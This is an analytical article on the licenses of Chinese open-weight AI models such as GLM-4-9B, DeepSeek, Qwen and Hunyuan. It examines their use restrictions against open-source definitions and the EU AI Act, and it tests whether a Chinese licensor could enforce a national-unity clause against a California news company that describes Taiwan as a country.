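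Both lists of forbidden uses have eleven items. DeepSeek dropped two, added two, reworded two and left the other seven essentially unchanged, including the bans on exploiting minors and on harassment.

The first item that DeepSeek deleted from CreativeML's list gives the example of profiling text to predict that someone will commit a crime. DeepSeek kept the ban on fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, so the deletion isn't clearly a favor to the Chinese police. A system that rejected asylum claims without human review would still breach the license, but a risk score that an officer reads before deciding might not.

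The deletion of the medical item suggests a commercial motive, since hospitals and public agencies are large customers. BigCode, a research project on models that write code, had similar doubts about both items but narrowed them instead of removing them as DeepSeek did. Its OpenRAIL license, which it used for the StarCoder model in 2023, bans medical advice only when someone means it to replace a professional's, and bans uses in justice and immigration only when the decision is fully automated. DeepSeek did not explain its choice in the license, so the commercial motive remains a guess.

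DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", a phrase that comes from OpenRAIL and that Google also used for Gemma. DeepSeek kept the heading "Updates and Runtime Restrictions" but deleted everything about updates.

A new paragraph in the body of the license describes the user as an "independent personal information processor", close to the term in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 for whoever decides how to handle people's data. Under the paragraph, the user alone bears the risk if the model contains personal information or copyrighted work.

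### Which terms fail the open-source definitions?

The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses that meet its ten criteria. The sixth criterion prohibits a license from restricting anyone's use of the program in a particular field of endeavor. A military ban fails this criterion, and so does Zhipu's national-security clause. CreativeML's ban on harassment also fails, because the criterion has no exception for well-intentioned restrictions.

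The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Tencent's exclusion of everyone in the European Union clearly violates it. User thresholds like Alibaba's and Meta's also seem to violate it, because they deny large companies the permission everyone else gets. On that reading, the *Qwen License Agreement* of September 2024 would not be an open-source license even if Alibaba replaced Chinese law and the Hangzhou courts with those of another country.

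Under the Initiative's notes on the fifth criterion, a license may warn users about export-control laws and remind them to obey, but it may not make obeying them a condition of the license. Alibaba's warning about export controls, taken alone, looks like an acceptable reminder, but Llama's ban on activities under the US arms rules does not.

None of the Open Source Definition's ten criteria mentions governing law or courts, and the Open Source Initiative has approved licenses that specify both. CeCILL 2.1, written by French research institutes, is governed by French law and sends unresolved disputes to the courts of Paris. The European Union Public Licence 1.2 applies the law of the licensor's own EU country, or Belgian law if the licensor has no seat in the EU. For most disputes, it gives exclusive jurisdiction to the court where the licensor lives or does its main business, a term nearly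 identical to DeepSeek's.

Governing-law clauses are treated differently because they do not forbid any use. They determine which law a judge uses to interpret permissions that everyone has received. An MIT license with an added sentence choosing Chinese law and a Hangzhou court would still meet all ten criteria of the Open Source Definition.

However, developers can write use restrictions that look like legal formalities. In the Yi community license of November 2023, for example, users appear to promise to obey mainland Chinese law, and that promise restricts how they may use the model.

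In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition, which covers the whole system and not just the license. It requires that anyone can use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", so terms that restrict use or require registration don't meet it. The Initiative concluded that BLOOM and StarCoder2, both under OpenRAIL licenses, would probably qualify if their developers changed the legal terms, and that Llama 2 did not qualify. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists the Llama 4 license as not recognized by the Initiative.

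The newer definition requires more than a permissive license. The developer must also release the training and inference code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025) use the MIT license, which is open source, but that alone doesn't make either model open-source AI under this definition.

### Are use restrictions worth having anyway?

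A term that fails an open source definition can still be useful. CreativeML Open RAIL-M deliberately departs from ordinary open source so that the licensor can act against misuse, as its preamble explains. Nobody can recall published weights, so a license is one of the few tools a developer keeps. A clear ban gives a hosting company a reason to cut off an abuser and lets honest users know which uses the developer considers unacceptable.

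One objection to use restrictions is that abusers don't read licenses. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), an essay by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, points out that lawsuits are also expensive and can recover only what the violator has, which may be little more than a promise to stop. Mitchell still thinks that terms can be worth having even if they sometimes fail. But he complains that developers who choose OpenRAIL want some result between perfect obedience and the freedom of the MIT license, and haven't worked out which.

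Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's Muse license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. If so, the license mainly burdens careful companies, whose lawyers have to study custom terms that no court has interpreted.

On balance, the case for restrictions is decent when the forbidden act is specific and nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, such as exploiting minors. It is much weaker for a national-security clause. Spies and saboteurs already face more serious consequences than a breach of a software license, so the clause probably won't deter them. The people most likely to take "national unity" seriously are journalists, academics and companies with business in China, most of whom intend no harm.

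### What a restriction can cost under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their weights and basic information about them are public. Their non-European developers also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, which saves a Chinese startup money.

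Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, sets a user threshold, or requires users to buy a separate commercial license for particular uses. The research-only GLM-130B license, the Qwen license of 2024 and the Llama 4 license therefore fail regardless of any military or security terms.

The guidelines are more lenient than the Open Source Initiative on safety. They allow terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. DeepSeek's license of October 2023, which still covered DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, is hard to classify under this rule. It is free and has no threshold, and its ban on exploiting minors is clearly the kind of term the guidelines allow. Its ban on "inappropriate content"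 is harder to justify, because users have no objective way to tell what it covers.

Zhipu could argue that its national-security clause is also about "security". The Commission would probably reject that argument, since the clause protects a single state, does not define its key words and covers "national unity", which has no obvious link to public safety. The guidelines do not discuss such a clause, and EU courts could read the Act differently. The guidelines do not treat a governing-law clause as disqualifying, so choosing Chinese law should not by itself make a developer lose the exemption.

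The license hardly matters here for the most powerful models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer that releases such a model under MIT has the same documentation duties as one that keeps its weights secret.

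## Could a Chinese licensor enforce the terms against a user abroad?

A Chinese licensor could probably win a case in China, but it would struggle to get an American court to enforce the judgment, especially one ordering a company to stop publishing something. A user with money, staff or customers in China is much more exposed to enforcement.

In a hypothetical case, a California company fine-tunes GLM-4-9B (trains it further on its own data) and uses the result in a news product that describes Taiwan as a country. Zhipu sues, alleging a breach of the 2024 license, which bans using the model to endanger "national security and unity". Zhipu's role as plaintiff is an assumption, because the license names the licensor only as the "glm-4-9b Model Team", which is probably not a legal entity.

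### Did the company agree to anything?

Zhipu first has to show that there is a contract. Under Alibaba's and Tencent's licenses, anyone who uses the model accepts the terms. *The glm-4-9b License* has no such provision, and a company that downloaded the weights may never have opened the license file. That company could cite *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), in which a federal appeals court applying California law held that people who downloaded free software had not accepted terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button.

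But a news product is commercial, and the license requires commercial users to register. A company that registered would find it hard to deny knowing the terms. If it didn't register, Zhipu would have a much simpler complaint that doesn't involve Taiwan, and its lawyers would probably lead with that.

Chinese law also gives the user a possible defense. Article 496 of the Civil Code requires the party supplying standard terms to draw attention to those that seriously affect the other party. If it doesn't, the other party can argue that those terms never became part of the contract.

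### Does anyone own the weights?

The license grants a "copyright license" over the model's parameters. If copyright doesn't protect parameters, the company never needed that permission, and Zhipu gains little by revoking it.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because a court could see them as purely functional. They also doubt that a contract can fully replace copyright, since some American courts refuse to enforce terms against copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. That objection is weaker for the national-unity clause, which restricts how people use the model as well as copying.

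A Chinese court has also declined to protect a model under copyright law. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, and a rival app launched a very similar effect seven weeks later. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair-competition law instead, according to *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, a post by the US law firm Schwegman. The Supreme People's Court later listed the dispute as a "typical case", which lower courts use as guidance.

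Zhipu could not easily use Douyin's argument. Douyin's rival had taken its parameters without permission and used them to compete for the same users. Zhipu published its weights for anyone to download, and a California news company isn't its competitor. Zhipu's case would therefore depend mostly on contract, which makes it more important whether the news company ever agreed to the terms.

### Would calling Taiwan a country breach the license?

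The license's Chinese text is about territorial unity, and China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 declares that Taiwan is part of China, so a judge in Beijing would find it hard to rule that calling Taiwan a country is unrelated to national unity.

The company's best arguments are about the wording. The clause bans behavior that "endangers" unity, and a news article in California arguably does not. Under Article 498 of the Civil Code, if a standard term has two possible readings, the court must choose the one less favorable to the party that supplied the term. The license also requires users to follow the law where they use the model, and the description is legal in California.

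Chinese judges sometimes require the party alleging a breach to prove it. Schwegman's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which a platform hid a user's post and banned him for a day because its software had flagged the text as unlabeled AI writing. The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform's labeling rule was part of its contract with the user. But the platform couldn't explain how it had reached its conclusion, so it lost and had to restore the post. That post was about learning to drive, however, and Zhipu would very probably win a dispute over content about Taiwan.

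### Could the Haidian court hear the case, and what could it order?

A Chinese licensor could almost certainly enforce the terms against a user abroad if there is a contract. *Developing Chinese Private International Law for Transnational Civil and Commercial Litigation* explains that amendments to China's Civil Procedure Law, in effect since January 1, 2024, changed the rules on jurisdiction, service of process and foreign judgments. Under Article 277, a Chinese court can hear a foreign-related dispute if the parties chose it in writing, and Chinese contract law treats retrievable electronic text as writing. Without a valid choice, Article 276 allows a case against a foreign defendant if, for example, the parties performed the contract in China, the defendant has property there that a court could seize, or the dispute has some other "appropriate connection" with China.

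The court could order the company to stop using the model and to pay damages. Douyin asked for both, seeking more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in damages, according to Schwegman's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Zhipu would have trouble proving a loss, because it lets registered companies use the model commercially for free. The order to stop would be more valuable to Zhipu than damages, but it is also harder to enforce abroad.

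### Would a California court give effect to the judgment?

To enforce a foreign ruling in California, Zhipu would need a court there to recognize it, meaning give it legal effect. A California statute favors recognizing foreign money judgments, but it doesn't cover an order to stop using a model. For that, a court would rely on comity, the looser principle of respect for other countries' courts. Conventus Law describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State refused to recognize a Chinese injunction against an American company, partly because the Chinese litigation wasn't final. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that also covers California, agreed.

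Money judgments have had more success abroad. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment against Robinson Helicopter, an American manufacturer. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* counts 21 Chinese judgments that foreign courts recognized between 2016 and 2025, which is up from nine in the previous decade but still very few.

New York courts ruled both ways in a single case, *Shanghai Yongrun*. In 2021 the trial court refused to enforce a Chinese judgment, reasoning that China's legal system as a whole lacked impartial tribunals. Conflict of Laws' *New York Court Denies Enforcement of Chinese Judgment* notes that every other court to consider the question had reached the opposite conclusion. An appeals court reversed the decision in March 2022, as Kruger (2022) reports in *New York’s Appellate Division Holds that Chinese Judgment Should Not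 Be Denied*. Transnational Litigation Blog describes the case as still under appeal.

The most worrying precedent for Zhipu is a ruling by a federal court in Northern California on March 31, 2026. Li Rui, once Mao Zedong's secretary and later a critic of the Communist Party, kept a diary that is now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. His widow sued in China, and in 2019 a Beijing court ordered Stanford to hand over his papers. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Who Owns the Li Manuscripts?*, the California judge gave four reasons for refusing to recognize that order:

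- The Chinese court had no jurisdiction over Stanford, which it named as a defendant only in the final judgment.
- It shut out Stanford's lawyers by demanding registration papers that didn't exist.
- China's official database of verdicts had no record of the case.
- There was evidence that the Party had influenced the proceedings.

The Haidian court could avoid the first three problems by naming the right company, letting its lawyers speak and publishing the judgment. The fourth would remain, because Taiwan is at least as politically sensitive as the diary of Mao's secretary. Legal scholars disagree about how much that sensitivity should matter. Bill Dodge argues that American courts should recognize Chinese judgments unless something went wrong in the particular case. Donald Clarke replies that Chinese courts can produce fair judgments, but outsiders usually can't tell which ones are fair.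 He also argues that political and commercial cases can't be cleanly separated, because the same judges hear both under the same pressures.

The company would also raise the public-policy defense, which lets a court refuse a judgment that offends its own basic principles. Courts seldom accept it in cases about Chinese judgments, as Transnational Litigation Blog notes, but most of those cases are about debts. A judgment that punishes a news publisher for describing Taiwan as a country would face a direct First Amendment objection. Zhipu would answer that it is enforcing a private promise. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) gives that argument some support, because the US Supreme Court allowed a man to sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret. But the public-policy defense would probably succeed. The newspapers had made a specific promise to one person, while the GLM clause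 is an undefined ban in a standard form, and it protects a government's position on a political question.

The company could also sue in California for a declaration that it did nothing wrong, as Stanford did a month after the widow filed her case. A win would be of little use in China. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) lists violation of China's public interest among five grounds on which Chinese courts refuse foreign judgments.

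Users outside the United States can't rely on the First Amendment. In 2026 the English High Court enforced a Chinese judgment for more than $2.1 million in a dispute over company shares, rejecting the argument that the process had been unfair (Solicitors Journal, *High Court enforces Chinese judgement in Xiong Wei v Wang Junhong dispute*). English courts can also refuse to enforce foreign judgments on public-policy grounds, but a London publisher's defense would be less certain than a Californian publisher's.

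### The same product under other licenses

If the company also used Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 to draw a map showing Taiwan as a separate country, Tencent could argue that the map disrespects the "moral standards of other countries or regions".

| | GLM-4-9B (2024) | Hunyuan Image 3.0 (2025) | GLM-4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Zhipu's own | Tencent's own | MIT |
| Term the licensor could invoke | Endangering "national security and unity" | Disrespect for other places' "moral standards" | None |
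| Does using the model count as acceptance? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Court | Haidian District, Beijing | Hong Kong, exclusive | None named |
| After a breach | Grant is revocable; no duty to delete | Tencent may terminate; user must delete the model | No content rule to breach |

Several steps would be easier for Tencent than for Zhipu. Under Tencent's license, using the model means accepting the terms, and a user who loses the license must delete the model. Hong Kong's courts follow the common law and publish reasoned judgments, many of them in English, so an American judge could see how the court reached its decision. Tencent would face the same First Amendment problem, and the user's lawyers could raise questions about Hong Kong's own national-security laws of 2020 and 2024. Since January 2024, Hong Kong and mainland courts have enforced most of each other's civil and commercial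 judgments, so Tencent could also use a Hong Kong judgment against a user's assets in Shanghai.

With GLM-4.5 there would be no dispute, because nothing in the MIT license concerns how the company describes Taiwan.

### What could the licensor do without winning abroad?

Zhipu could start by emailing a foreign company to revoke its license. The weights would stay on the company's servers and keep working. But an investor or a buyer doing due diligence might not like a product built on a model whose developer has withdrawn permission, so the email could hurt the company even if it has no legal force.

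If the company has published its fine-tuned weights, Zhipu could ask the hosting platform to take them down. US law gives platforms a strong incentive to act on copyright complaints, but Zhipu would have to allege copyright infringement, and it is doubtful that copyright covers weights. The company can also contest the removal, and the platform can then restore the files unless Zhipu sues. A takedown request doesn't affect a model that the company runs privately on its own machines.

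A company with a Beijing office has far more to lose. Zhipu could enforce a Chinese judgment against the company's bank accounts in China and money that Chinese customers owe it. If the company didn't comply, a court could also use the Civil Procedure Law to stop the executives responsible from leaving the country. A manager facing that risk might reasonably advise headquarters to change the article.

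The Chinese government can apply this kind of pressure without a license clause. In January 2018 the authorities in Shanghai made Marriott shut down its Chinese website and app for a week because a customer questionnaire had listed Taiwan and Tibet as countries. The license adds fairly little to the risk that a company with a large business in China already faces.

### How the terms travel downstream

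Sea AI Lab in Singapore built Sailor, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. A Sailor repository includes Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement*, dated November 30, 2023. That license allows only non-commercial use, and anyone who passes on the model or a version of it must include a copy of the license. Alibaba may terminate the license for a breach, after which the user must delete the model. Chinese law governs the license, and the courts of Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction.

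A student in Jakarta who downloads a model from a lab in Singapore can be bound by a license that requires disputes to be heard in Hangzhou. The license has no national-security clause that could restrict what she writes about Taiwan.

GLM-4-9B's license would similarly require our California company to include a copy with its fine-tuned model and put "glm-4" at the start of the model's name. Tencent goes further by requiring distributors to write its use restrictions into their own agreements as enforceable terms. That matters because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, terms of service can bind only people who deal with the AI company. A user three steps down the chain may not have agreed to any terms, particularly if somebody earlier in the chain renamed the model and removed the license file.

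### Has anyone enforced these terms?

Henderson and Lemley found that, as of December 2024, no model creator anywhere had sought damages or an injunction over its terms of use, though some had suspended accounts. They considered some misuse a perfect test case. People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which its license seems to forbid, but no developer had sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models, but that was a public lawsuit, not a developer enforcing its license.

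Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of whom worked at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military-intelligence tool called ChatBIT. This clearly breached Llama's military ban. Meta said the use was unauthorized and played down the importance of a single outdated model. If a company with Meta's resources responded to China's military with a statement, Zhipu seems unlikely to pursue a small publisher in California.

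Chinese courts have enforced open-source licenses within China. In 2021 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court treated the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified software to share their source code, as a contract. It held that a company that broke the license lost its permission and infringed copyright. Just Security writes that breaking an AI service's user agreement may likewise lead to copyright infringement. The Douyin ruling makes infringement less likely for model weights but does not affect the contract claim. None of these rulings interprets a national-security clause.

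A license can also change behavior without any enforcement. Arunderan, in *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image-generation software, asked whether people in the EU could publish videos made with Tencent's model, and repeated a rumor that a YouTuber had removed one because of the license. The rumor is weak evidence, and it concerns Tencent's exclusion of Europe rather than the clauses discussed here. But the question shows that license terms can worry users without the licensor taking any action.

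### Do the terms import political risk?

Seth Hays argues in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that companies that adopt Chinese models bind themselves to contracts shaped by Chinese regulation. His main example is Tencent's clause about other countries' moral standards, which closely matches a Chinese rule on AI-generated content. He thinks the clause could cover a description of the Cultural Revolution or of Taiwan's status, and he warns that Chinese courts would hear any dispute. He proposes a neutral forum such as Singapore, London "or even Hong Kong".

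Hays is right that the wording is vague and that vague wording gives power to whoever interprets it. But the Hunyuan Image 3.0 license, which contains the clause he quotes, already gives Hong Kong's courts exclusive jurisdiction, so the neutral forum he proposes is in place and the clause is still just as vague. A neutral forum could even make things worse for users, because an American court would recognize a judgment from London or Singapore more readily than one from Haidian, in Beijing. Deleting the clause would be better.

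He also cites research showing that Chinese models account for 17.1% of global downloads, compared with 15.8% for American models. That figure overstates the exposure to these terms, because many current models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, have standard licenses without them. His suggestion that governments monitor whether Chinese developers use their licenses abusively is a good one, partly because little is known about enforcement since 2024.

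American politicians have mostly worried about issues other than national-security and governing-law clauses. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. None of its five main findings, as listed by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is about these clauses. The findings concern hard-to-track adoption, low prices, copying from American models, dependence on China, and security risks that ordinary tests may miss. The foreword does object to new licenses that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, because a model that is cheap to adopt may become expensive to keep. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work. That ban would cover models under the MIT license as well as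 those under Zhipu's 2024 license.

The same inquiry did raise political content as a problem with the models themselves. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee listed covert censorship first among three categories of severe risk. For our news company, censorship is a more practical concern than license enforcement. If GLM-4-9B had learned to avoid calling Taiwan a country, the company would find the problem during testing, long before it received a legal complaint from the licensor.
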